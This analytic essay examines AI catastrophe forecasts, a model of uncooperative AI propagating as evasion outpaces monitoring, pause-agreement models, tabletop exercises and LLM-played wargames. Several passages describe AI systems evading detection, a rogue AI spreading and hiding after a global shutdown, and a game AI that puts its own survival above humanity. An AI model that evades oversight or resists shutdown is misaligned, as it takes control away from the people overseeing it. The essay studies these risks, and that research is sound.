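The apparent fall in risk also reverses if survival, rather than disaster, requires several steps. Suppose a disaster needs two steps, and each has a probability that is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their mean is 25%, the same as for two steps of exactly 50%, but their median is 9%. If survival needs the two steps instead, the median chance of survival is 9%, so the median risk is 91%, compared with a mean of 75%. Being less sure of the inputs appears to lower the risk in the first case and raise it in the second, but both effects come from using the median.

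Bates's distribution can still be useful for choosing research. If the risk really is either very low or very high, as in the doomed-or-safe ensemble, it is very useful to learn which. Bates found that forecasts below 3% and above 35% differed most usefully on whether a misbehaving AI could go on to take power from nearly everyone. The self-described experts put the probability of this at 76% and the whole sample put it at 57%, which accounts for most of the difference between their totals. But the 1.6% figure doesn't justify expecting fewer catastrophes than the mean implies.

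### A model with weights for rival arguments

The same project built an interactive version of Carlsmith's model that runs in a web browser. Users set the probability of each step with sliders, or load the answers that Open Philanthropy collected from reviewers of Carlsmith's report. The reviewers' median overall probability of catastrophe was 9.15%, but their estimates varied enormously. A few reviewers have no overall estimate because they were reluctant to accept the six steps.

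The model can also fit a distribution to the reviewers' answers for each step and combine these distributions by Monte Carlo simulation. In one of the resulting plots, half of the synthetic experts put the risk below 1%, although the median real reviewer's estimate was about 9%. This is probably because the simulation treats the steps as independent. Real reviewers who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about others, but a synthetic expert usually combines optimistic answers on some steps with pessimistic answers on others.

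The modellers added a separate part for the outside view, which covers arguments that don't fit Carlsmith's chain. One such argument is that humans dominate other species because of their intelligence, and could lose that position to something more intelligent. Users judge how likely these arguments make a catastrophe, then choose how much weight to give that estimate relative to the one from the six steps. Both estimates and the weight are opinions. For example, if the steps give 5%, the outside view gives 20%, and the user trusts the steps three times as much, a simple weighted average is 8.75%.

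This only partly handles disagreement about structure. The modellers wrote that deeply merging inside and outside views seems nearly impossible, and they had only one detailed inside-view model. A user who thinks disaster is the default can't express that properly by moving the sliders in Carlsmith's model. The modellers suggested building a second model, in which survival requires several successes in a row, and comparing the two.

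They hoped a shared model would help opponents find out where they disagree. They cite a dispute over what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara, in which a model helped 20 of 22 organisations agree on a plan after decades of deadlock. The parties in that dispute could study the platforms and the marine life around them. But AI forecasters who use a model to locate their disagreement may have no evidence to settle it.

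### Does a long chain bias the result downward?

Carlsmith's worry that extra steps lower the product is close to what Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, called the multiple-stage fallacy. Respondents to Bates's survey also estimated the overall chance of catastrophe directly, which allows a rough test of this worry.

The average direct answer was 23.2%, compared with 18.7% from multiplying the probabilities of the steps. Among the self-described experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Multiplying gave an estimate about a fifth lower for the whole group and a quarter lower for the experts, as Yudkowsky and Carlsmith would expect.

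But this could happen without any error in how people judged the steps, if those who gave a high probability for one step tended to give high probabilities for others. Bates's 18.7% is the product of the group's averages, while each direct answer comes from one person. Suppose that answers to each of the four steps with the lowest averages have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, and that every pair of these steps has a correlation of 0.3. These two numbers are invented, but not extreme. The average of the individual products would then be about 24% higher than the product of the averages, which is the whole gap. Respondents also weren't especially reluctant to give high probabilities, since they averaged 97% for the first step. Anyone with the individual answers could settle the matter by multiplying each person's probabilities for the steps and comparing the product with that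 person's direct estimate.

Bates tried to test the effect of chain length by merging some of the six steps to leave four. This produced fewer extremely low forecasts but hardly changed the geometric mean. The stable mean is weak evidence that chain length doesn't matter, because multiplying a respondent's answers for two steps and treating the product as one step leaves the geometric mean the same by arithmetic. A real test would ask one group about the six steps and another group about the four.

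So the evidence that the number of steps biases estimates downward is modest, and a bias of a fifth or a quarter is small compared with the disagreement between reviewers. It is also much smaller than the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% that comes from changing the kind of average.

The choice of which outcome, disaster or survival, needs a chain of conditions probably matters more. Nate Soares expects disaster unless many things go right, partly because many groups are working on powerful AI and any one of them could cause a catastrophe. On the opposing view, a long list of requirements for survival is too demanding, because people have usually got through earlier dangers without a complete plan. Neither side can settle the disagreement by refining the probabilities in its own chain. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that one set of factors may not suit every route to disaster, since some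 routes need very little independent action by AI. It proposes working through each route separately and checking for weaknesses they share, and gives no overall probability.

### Cooperative and uncooperative AI workforces

In 2026 EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, published a model of how one generation of AI affects the next, which Carlsmith's chain doesn't represent. The model, written mainly by David Johnston, follows two workforces of AI systems as they build their successors. Johnston counts AI work as uncooperative if a mature later audit would flag it as misbehaviour and it tends to pass the same behaviour on to later systems.

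Let q be the uncooperative share of all AI work on building AI. It changes according to

q′ = γ(U/F − q)

U = (1 − O) × (k_c × c + k_h × h + k_u × q).

Here F is all newly produced AI labour and U is the uncooperative part of it, so q moves towards the uncooperative share of new labour, at a speed set by γ. The cooperative share is c, and h is the ratio of human to AI labour, which shrinks as AI labour grows. The leakage rates k_c and k_h are the fractions of cooperative AI work and human work that accidentally produce uncooperative AI. How well uncooperative AI reproduces itself compared with cooperative AI is k_u, and O is the share of misbehaviour that developers have found and fixed. The prime in q′ means change per unit of growth in AI labour, not per year, so a fast takeoff and a slow one follow the same path.

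O depends on a separate contest. If b is the stock of problems that developers have found but not fixed, s the stock they have fixed, and e the stock of ways to escape detection, then

O = s / (b + s + e).

People and cooperative AI add to b, and developers move problems from b to s at a steady rate. The stock e grows because larger and more automated systems are harder to watch, and because uncooperative AI works to evade detection. More uncooperative AI therefore leads to more evasion, fewer fixes and still more uncooperative AI.

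With Johnston's central values, the uncooperative share starts at 5% and settles at about 25%. This end point can be calculated by hand from the equations. If developers kept detecting half of all misbehaviour, the share would settle near 16%, but the extra evasion lowers detection to about a third, which raises the share to 25%. If AI keeps growing at the assumed pace, the share passes 10%, which Johnston somewhat arbitrarily treats as high risk, about 1.4 years after AI labour matches human labour.

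Some of the central values come from data, though often indirectly:

| Input | Central value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour that developers observe | 2.5% | OpenAI's monitoring of real use and Google DeepMind's simulated tests |
| Share of misbehaviour they detect | 50% | Tests of AI monitors, with catch rates of 30% to 90%, and figures from cybersecurity |
| Rate of fixing known problems | 1.27 | Falling misbehaviour scores in five Anthropic reports |
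| Leakage from human work | 0.062 | Calculated by assuming that today's uncooperative share is stable |
| Leakage from cooperative AI | 0.062 | Set equal to human leakage |
| Self-reproduction of uncooperative AI | 1 | A starting point without strong evidence |
| Advantage of evasion over monitoring | 2 | A guess; Johnston sees no strong reason why it couldn't be 10 |

Dividing 2.5% by 50% gives the starting share of 5%. This assumes that all current misbehaviour is the kind that passes itself on, which Johnston says isn't true today but may become truer. If only a tenth of it is, the uncooperative share ends up around 1.5%. This assumption therefore determines whether the central path is above or below the high-risk line.

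Changing the initial uncooperative share or human leakage doesn't alter the final uncooperative share, because human work becomes a negligible part of the total. The share stays below 10% if leakage from cooperative AI is about half the central value, if uncooperative AI reproduces itself at least 30% less well than cooperative AI, or if monitoring is about three times as effective. Fixing known problems faster helps less because developers can only fix what they have found, so they would have to do it about six times as fast to get the same result.

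For the ensemble, Johnston drew seven inputs independently and rejected combinations in which detection would be changing implausibly fast today. The uncooperative share of AI stayed below 10% in 35% of the runs. The other 65% isn't a probability of catastrophe, because reaching 10% isn't itself a catastrophe and Johnston considers the model unreliable once uncooperative AI is common.

The 35% also depends heavily on how Johnston drew the leakage rate. Most draws came from a range of 0.006 to 0.22, with intervals of equal ratio equally likely, so a value between 0.01 and 0.02 was as likely as one between 0.1 and 0.2. The rest came from a higher range. With everything else at its central value, a good outcome requires leakage below about 0.03, and around 37% of the draws met that condition. If Johnston had drawn evenly across the main range instead, only about 9% would have met it. Other inputs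 also affect whether a run ends well, so the share of good runs wouldn't fall by exactly that much, but it would probably fall a lot.

The runs are more informative about warning signs. Among runs in which observed misbehaviour was no higher than today's when AI labour matched human labour, 60% ended well, compared with 29% of the others. When AI labour reached five times human labour, the figures were 79% and 22%. However, every run that ended well had a counterpart that ended badly, and the two runs' rates of observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of each other indefinitely. A low rate of observed misbehaviour is therefore some evidence of safety, but does not prove it.

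Unlike the timeline models, this one also has a version that includes randomness within each run. When leakage and self-reproduction varied moderately over time, the share of good runs fell from 35% to between 25% and 29%, and larger swings reduced it to as little as 20%. Good and bad luck don't cancel out, because uncooperative AI that spreads during a bad period can sustain itself afterwards.

The model implies that newer audits should find more misbehaviour in the same older AI system, and Anthropic's published scores mostly show this. But almost anyone would expect better audits to find more, so this does little to support the feedback loop. A better test is Johnston's prediction that observed misbehaviour will start to curve upward as AI takes over more of the work, unless developers put more effort into preventing it.

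### The risk figures behind Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) describes what the group thinks governments should do. In the plan, the United States and China agree to control AI chips jointly and inspect each other's data centres, and they delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, explains that the delay isn't longer because the agreement might collapse or a secret project might catch up.

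*How to pace the US frontier*, a follow-up post from the AI Futures Project that August, gives two risk figures. One of its proposals is for outside assessors to estimate how much risk each AI company is creating, and for the government to set a limit. Companies would make a safety case, an argument with evidence that their work stays within the limit. In the post's hypothetical example, assessors think that going from an Automated Coder to AI better than top experts at nearly everything would take 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. With safety cases, the risk could fall to around 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China.

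The post gives these numbers "for the sake of example" and says its writers are highly uncertain. The numbers did not come from a simulation, and they apply to regulation by the United States alone, not the international agreement in Plan A. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt Plan A, and that the plan's authors give it or something like it a 5% to 20% chance of happening.

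The post converts the 40% into a risk limit of about 1% per company per month. If three companies each run a 1% risk every month for 18 months, and the risks are independent, the total risk is 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42%. A slower takeoff would need a lower average monthly limit to keep the same total.

By November the example had become the basis of a much more elaborate model. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies how long an agreement to pause AI development could last between a leading country and one that is six months behind. The monthly hazard, or rate of catastrophe, in each country is

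λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S).

F is the capability of the country's AI, h is the danger of using AI at that level, and k is the danger of moving to a higher one. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which lowers both dangers. H is the total hazard over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

Gan chose the size of the hazard so that a single country at full speed has a 75% risk, so the model provides no evidence for that figure. Gan also set the growth rate of safety knowledge so that a 12-month pause for safety research lowers the risk from 75% to 40%. This implies that a year of such research removes about 64% of the danger at every later stage. If the August example had used 60% instead of 40%, the same calculation would give about 36%. Nobody has measured this effect, and Gan is clear that the numbers describe a scenario and aren't estimates.

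When a second country is added, the simulated chance of a catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. A joint pause of 12 months lowers it to 27%, and one of 36 months lowers it to 2.3%. Gan also tested a monthly limit on risk, much like the one in the August post, in the leading country alone. The limit lowered that country's risk from 75% to 65% but raised the global risk from 80% to 97%, because the leader slowed down late and the other country caught up when AI was most dangerous.

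Whether an agreement would hold also depends on the 75% full-speed risk. Gan treats a pause as workable while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains. In the main example, which uses invented values for what each country wants, the pause is workable until month 18.9. If the two governments judge the dangers as the scenario does, it is workable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. With a full-speed risk of 25% instead of 75%, it stops being workable almost at once.

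The results for a joint pause also depend on the assumption that the danger ends everywhere when the first country completes its takeoff, perhaps because that country can then protect the world from the other country's AI. Under this assumption, a 24-month joint pause leaves a 7% chance of catastrophe. The chance rises to 79% if the other country carries on and its AI remains dangerous.

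## Games in which people play out the transition

In Gan's model, the length of a pause depends partly on invented values for what each government wants. In a tabletop exercise, the players decide such things themselves. They can bluff, misread each other or try something that no modeller thought to include. But each run takes hours, so the published series contain only dozens of runs.

### How a game of Intelligence Rising works

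Intelligence Rising grew out of a role-playing exercise that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge first tried in 2017. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours of play. Players usually form four teams: the American and Chinese governments, an American technology company such as Alphabet or Microsoft, and a Chinese one such as Tencent or Baidu. A facilitator acts as referee and narrator.

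Each turn covers about two years. A team chooses two actions in its own words, such as recruiting a rival's researchers or blockading Taiwan, and divides its own researchers among AI projects. No team knows what the others have chosen until the facilitator resolves all the moves together. Some moves stay secret even then, so a company can sign a treaty against further AI research and secretly continue that research. According to the slides that introduce the game to players, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, at least one of the two actions must be public, and a game has four to six rounds of about half an hour.

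Research follows a technology tree, a chart of which advances make others possible. Its two branches are language models and AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. The top of the tree has two forms of transformative AI, a single system that pursues goals and a large collection of AI services. The facilitator also keeps scores for world stability and for each team's budget and military, diplomatic and cyber power.

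Dice rolls determine whether many actions succeed. A five or six on a six-sided die counts as a success, so each die has a one-in-three chance of success. If a team rolled three dice and needed only one success, its chance would be 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. But the facilitator decides which actions need a roll and what happens after a success or failure. When the American government tries to nationalise a company, for example, the facilitator requires extra rolls to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge.

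A team wins if it safely develops transformative AI, or if it keeps one of its powers three points above everyone else's for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if any team builds transformative AI without enough safety measures. Players usually make one last roll to determine whether the measures were enough. Several teams often reach transformative AI on the same turn, and each then rolls separately. If each system had an 80% chance of being safe, the chance that all of them were safe would be 64% with two systems and 51% with three.

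A facilitator could repeat the final roll to see how much of the ending was luck. Replaying the players' decisions is harder, because by then they know each other's secrets.

### What happened in the 43 games

The companies almost always raced each other when research was public. They spent much time telling governments how much safety mattered, but neglected it in their own research until near the end. Theft of algorithmic secrets or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, was among the most common events. Players who had led for the whole game sometimes learned in the last turns that a rival had already copied their work.

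Teams also tended to split along national lines. The players for China and its technology company often spent most of the game at the same table, although nobody had told them to work together. In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind attacked to stop the leading bloc from finishing. In around a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan to take its chip factories, and in a few games somebody used nuclear weapons.

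Good endings almost always required coordination between rivals, which was rare and fragile. In the few games where parties agreed to slow down or to develop transformative AI jointly, the facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one cheated.

As the facilitators remember it, no team that was ready to deploy transformative AI ever chose to wait because of safety concerns, even though the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. This is surprising given who played. In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common. But the rules give a team a reason to hurry, since a rival may win while it waits. There also seems to have been at least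 one exception, in a game where the player for China had already gained a decisive advantage in cyber power. With no serious rival left, that player risked little by waiting and chose to spend years checking a system's safety before fully deploying it.

The findings rest mainly on the memories of three facilitators, so an exception could easily be missed. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that facilitators filled in a form after only 17 of the games. To prepare the paper, each of the three reread the forms from their own games and listed answers to three broad questions. A colleague who had not run any games then helped them group the answers. The paper reports most patterns in words such as "often" and "in a few games", which can't be turned into frequencies.

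The form also asked facilitators to rank eleven themes, including espionage, military threats and competition for researchers, so they were already looking for several of the things they later reported as recurring. The three facilitators had also helped design the game, and they regularly swapped lessons between sessions. They acknowledge all of this. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) was less careful, and reported that the project validates growing alarm about runaway competition. The games do show how a race could go wrong, but many of the players and all three facilitators were alarmed before the games began.

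### Exercises that start from AI 2027

The AI Futures Project runs an exercise in which AI improves at the pace of its *AI 2027* scenario. The AI researcher Steven Adler describes a session with about a dozen players, whose roles included a US president, a chief of staff and a single representative of everyone working on AI safety. Each 30-minute round stood for a few months. Adler played the AI and rolled dice at the start to set its values. The AI wasn't malicious, but it would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity.

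Adler points out that a human player's plans are probably worse than anything a superintelligence would come up with, which could make the AI side too weak. The AI side could also be too strong if the other players assume that a superintelligence would succeed at whatever its player proposes. Nobody in the room can check a ruling about how persuasive or good at hacking such a system would be.

An ending can depend on this kind of assumption. In *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a participant recalls a session in Washington in which the AI openly went rogue and the players shut down AI systems all over the world. The shutdown took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players counted this as a loss because most of them agreed afterwards that the AI would probably find a way to regain power. They didn't play that part out, so the result depended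 on their opinion about what would have happened next.

The opening position also strongly affects who wins. One person played two variants of the exercise. The humans won easily when the American government was competent, very worried about AI and leading an international pause. The AIs won easily when the competent, worried government was China's instead. A 50% rate of AI victory across those two sessions would reflect the organisers' choice of openings.

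The AI Futures Project does not appear to have published a tally of how its exercises ended. Participants' accounts can't replace one, since people are more likely to write about dramatic games. The exercises also aren't an independent check on the *AI 2027* scenario, because it drew on about 25 earlier exercises.

### RAND's crisis games

RAND, a nonprofit American research organisation, runs a series of games called Infinite Potential. RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 hours of players' time. Players need no preparation. Typically, 10 to 16 of them spend two hours on a crisis that RAND has written in advance.

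*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a game in which players acted as the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack hits the country and nobody knows who is behind it. In the second, set about a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents caused the attack and are spreading through the world's computer systems.

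The players' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. Those who suspected China wanted responses incompatible with the ones for terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought that if a rogue AI was responsible, it might already have spread too far for an effective response. They wanted faster ways to analyse AI systems, backup communications, and a plan for finding and shutting down infected machines.

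Other scenarios begin with a rivalry between states. In Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times, China announces a $200 billion effort to build human-level AI within a year, while an American company says it has already done so. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players who expected whoever came first to gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. In Cyber Surprise, a new Chinese AI system starts closing the security holes that American spies rely on, and cyberattacks follow. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* reports that many players in its six sessions favoured sabotage or other strong measures before the opportunity disappeared, though they couldn't be sure who had launched the attacks.

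By 2026 RAND's series had grown. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers 26 games, and another RAND report covers 26 games from five scenarios. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* covers 17, and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven. These figures can't be added up, because the two 26-game reports share a scenario and may share games.

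In all these scenarios, the organisers supply the crisis, so the games can provide evidence about how people respond to it but not about how likely it is. Suppose players failed to contain a rogue AI in half of their games. If such an AI has a 2% chance of appearing, the chance that one appears and isn't contained is 1%. If it has a 40% chance of appearing, that risk is 20%. A session of Robot Insurgency covers only part of a run. It doesn't provide even a failure rate, because it stops when the players have given their advice and nobody finds out whether the advice would have worked.

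RAND's Tsunami game has a wider scope. Players act as national leaders who are developing human-level AI and bringing it into their societies while also dealing with economic, military and cultural problems. RAND used the game to explore how such AI might change relations between states. *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) presents the results as lessons about how nations might behave and how to design such games.

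### Could the outcomes serve as probabilities?

If an outcome never occurred in the 43 games of Intelligence Rising, its chance in each game could still be nearly 7%, by the rule of three. One overlooked case would raise that limit to about 11%. If only the 17 games with forms count as properly recorded, the limit for an outcome absent from all 17 is 16%. For an outcome absent from all four runs of a RAND scenario, it is 53%.

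Even these limits are too low, because the games weren't independent. The same three facilitators ran all 43, and most players came from overlapping circles in Europe and North America. When cases come in groups, statisticians often estimate how many independent cases they are worth:

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1) × r).

Here N is the number of games, m is the number in each group, and r is the correlation between games in the same group. With three groups of about 14 games and an invented correlation of 0.2, the 43 games give about as much information as 12 independent games. The upper limit on the probability of an outcome that never occurred rises from 7% to about 22%. This estimate is rough and ignores the links between facilitators.

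A wider margin doesn't correct for biases that push every game the same way. The designers set up the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and the finding that governments are slow to react comes partly from that rule. The finding that nationalisation is easier in China partly reflects the extra rolls that facilitators require of the American team. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that China usually behaved more consistently and responsibly than the United States, but most of the people playing Chinese leaders were Westerners, and many were less comfortable in those roles.

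The designers also set the pace of progress. In 2019 they made AI advance faster than their own median forecasts, partly to startle players and partly to keep world politics recognisable throughout the game. Real progress was closer to the game's pace than they had expected, so the assumption looks more reasonable in hindsight. But a faster game still leaves less time for negotiation, and nobody has measured how much this changes the endings.

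Catastrophe rates would be especially hard to interpret because facilitators differed in how they judged the safety of an advanced AI system, and that judgement set the odds for the final roll. If one facilitator gave most systems a 50% chance of being safe and another gave them 90%, their games would end in catastrophe at very different rates even if the players made the same choices. The rates would mostly reflect the facilitators' own estimates.

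The designers present the games as tools for teaching and preparation, not as a way to measure risk. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe Intelligence Rising as primarily a teaching tool that can also help people explore plausible futures. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk says on its *Intelligence Rising* page that the design lets decision-makers stress-test their assumptions. Girven describes the goal of RAND's series as "not prediction but preparedness".

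Still, the three facilitators say that running the games made them much more worried about a war over AI. This can be reasonable if they had underrated an argument that came up in the games. A country that expects to lose everything when its rival deploys transformative AI has a motive to attack first. Readers can judge that argument for themselves, however often it came up, and it is a much better reason to worry than the number of games in which players attacked.

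Games could provide better evidence about comparisons. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* calls for wargames built like experiments, with controlled conditions and enough repetitions to test a hypothesis. It says that most of the games it reviewed that were described as analytic have not adequately measured statistical significance or accounted for errors and biases. An organiser could, for example, randomly assign groups to play with or without a treaty that lets inspectors check data centres. Biases that affect both versions equally would then matter less.

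If such a treaty cut the share of disastrous endings from 50% to 25%, the organiser would need about 58 games with the treaty and 58 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That total of 116 is nearly three times as many games as the three facilitators ran in four years. This is one reason why some researchers now give the roles to language models.

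## Games played by language models

The 116 games needed to test an inspection treaty would take human players years, but language models could play them in an afternoon. A program gives each model its role and the situation, collects its move, works out the result and repeats this until the game ends. The organiser can count how often each outcome occurs, then change one rule and run the games again. Unlike people, the models start each game with no memory of the last one.

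*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) introduced Snow Globe, an early system for games in which players describe their moves in ordinary language. AI or people can handle any stage, from writing the scenario to analysing the result. One of the first trials was an exercise about an AI incident. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, lists uses for the system that include running many fully automated games to anticipate possible outcomes.

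### Attack or do nothing

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) uses repeated games to test some old theories about war. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. A player does best by attacking while the other does nothing. Peace is next best, then mutual attack, and the worst result is to do nothing and be attacked. The game lasts at most ten rounds, but the players are told only that the number is unknown.

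Chupilkin also tried three variations: adding a third player, telling the players there would be exactly ten rounds, and letting them send public messages. Each of four models played 20 games in each of the four conditions, 320 in all. The table gives the percentage that ended in war.

| Model | Basic game | Three players | Known last round | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
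| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

When the players know which round is last, the result follows a textbook argument. Neither player has future peace to protect in round ten, so both should attack. If both expect that, they should also attack in round nine, and so on back to the start. Some models wrote out this argument before attacking, and they had probably learned it from textbooks. People in laboratory games of this kind, by contrast, often cooperate until near the end.

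Adding a third player raises the war rate partly because one more player might attack. If each player had attacked as readily as in the basic game, and independently of the others, the overall war rate would have risen from 65% to about 71%. Most of the remaining ten-point rise comes from Sonnet, which never attacked in the two-player game but had wars in 6 of its 20 three-player games.

In the basic game, 51 of the 52 wars began in the first round, so most of these games depended on one decision made with no history. The prompt ranks the four outcomes but doesn't specify whether ten peaceful rounds are worth more than one. Sonnet treated them as worth more and wrote of a "stream" of good outcomes, while GPT-5 attacked to avoid the worst outcome. Some of the difference between the models may therefore come from how they resolved this ambiguity.

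The 65% war rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points if we treat the 80 basic games as independent. Because the rates for individual models range from 0% to 95%, the standard error rises to about 22 points if we treat the four models as a sample of all the models that might have played. More games with the same four would hardly reduce it. The direction of the effects is more reliable. Messages lowered the war rate for three models, and Sonnet's rate was already 0%. Chupilkin presents the games as a way to test theories and generate hypotheses, and warns against reading them as direct evidence about states.

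### One AI race, played by people and by models

Two 2026 papers allow a closer comparison, because people and models played the same game. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. They also earned points:

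| Own choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize. A player who won or tied could still suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

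In an average race, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. A player who always chooses Unsafe against a Safe rival can expect about 109 points if the maximum risk is 10%, 49 if it is 60%, and 12 if it is 90%. The Safe rival gets only 5. So each player has reason to fear being left behind, even when the risk is high enough that both would do better if they both chose Safe.

The main analysis covered 338 people in 172 pairs. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% risk than at 60%, but found no significant difference. A test of each person's attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. The rival's last move mattered more. For a player who was level and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. People who were behind also tended to take more risks.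 These last two findings came from unplanned analyses, so they need confirming.

The game also leaves out the most important risk in the transition, which is that the winner of a race to build transformative AI could cause a catastrophe that also harms the losers. In the game, a setback hurts only the player who suffers it, and a player who finishes behind faces no setback at all.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the same race with seven models, each playing against itself. They compared 60 records of play from each model with 340 from people. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano came closest, at 54%. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%, while three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

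The averages understate the difference between people and the models. Pham and colleagues used an algorithm to group records with similar sequences of moves, and it found eleven patterns. People produced all eleven. All of Opus 5's records fell into two patterns, as did 93% of Sonnet 5's, and 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three, but about half of GPT-5.4-nano's were too irregular to fit any pattern.

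Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. Hardly any of its races were therefore close to its average Unsafe rate of 33%, and repeating a race at the same risk level gives nearly the same result. People at each risk level ranged from almost always choosing Safe to almost always choosing Unsafe.

The comparison somewhat favours people. There were more human records, and they made up nearly half of the data in which the algorithm looked for patterns. Two copies of a model are also more likely to behave alike than two strangers are. But the models' smaller samples can't explain much of the gap, because a pattern that made up 5% of a model's play would have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 60 independent records.

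Researchers can add variety by telling each model what sort of person to be. When Pham and colleagues changed the description of a company's executive from the most cautious to the boldest, Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The researcher's choice of descriptions would then determine the spread of behaviour. Role-playing may also produce too little variety. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a test of policy simulations, notes that models playing assigned roles tend to agree too much.

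Some models may also fail to keep track of the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. A researcher who looked only at the model's moves could mistake an arithmetic error for a risky strategy. This model was not one of the seven, and larger models may do much better.

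### Why rare outcomes need variety

Too little variety may not matter for an average, but it can ruin an estimate of a rare outcome. Suppose we score leaders on their willingness to take risks, and a disaster follows if a leader scores above 80. Human leaders' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 15, so about 2.3% of them are above 80. The scores of models playing the leaders also follow a bell curve with an average of 50, but their standard deviation is 5, so only about one in a billion is above 80.

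A researcher who compared the averages would find no difference. But with five leaders in each run, people would cause a disaster in about 11% of runs and the models in almost none. Even if the models varied more, with a standard deviation of 10, people would still produce 17 times as many leaders above 80.

Low variety can also make a disaster look too likely. If both groups averaged 85, about 63% of the human leaders would be above the threshold, compared with 84% of the models. Players who are too alike push the frequency of disaster towards 0% or 100%, depending on which side of the threshold their average falls.

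Using one model for every role causes a similar problem. Suppose a false alarm leads to war only if two officers both believe it, and each has a 10% chance of believing it. The chance of war is 1% if they judge independently, but 10% if they are copies of one model and always make the same mistakes as each other.

### Nuclear crises and student exercises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's move. It then announced an intended action and chose its real one, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

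The models played 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Claude used at least tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting position, which made up 7% of choices.

Deadlines seemed to reverse the results. In games against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four without a deadline and won six of eight with one. Claude won all six without a deadline and only two of six with one. Payne acknowledges that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. The results still fit Chupilkin's finding that a known last round makes some models much more aggressive.

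Payne's games also include chance within a run. With a small probability, the program replaced a model's chosen action with a more extreme one, to represent an accident or an unauthorised attack. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because accidents escalated lesser nuclear choices by GPT-5.2. The frequency of the worst outcome therefore depended heavily on an accident rate that Payne had set. Each pair of models met only six times, in varied scenarios, so the tournament provides little evidence about how often the same crisis would end the same way.

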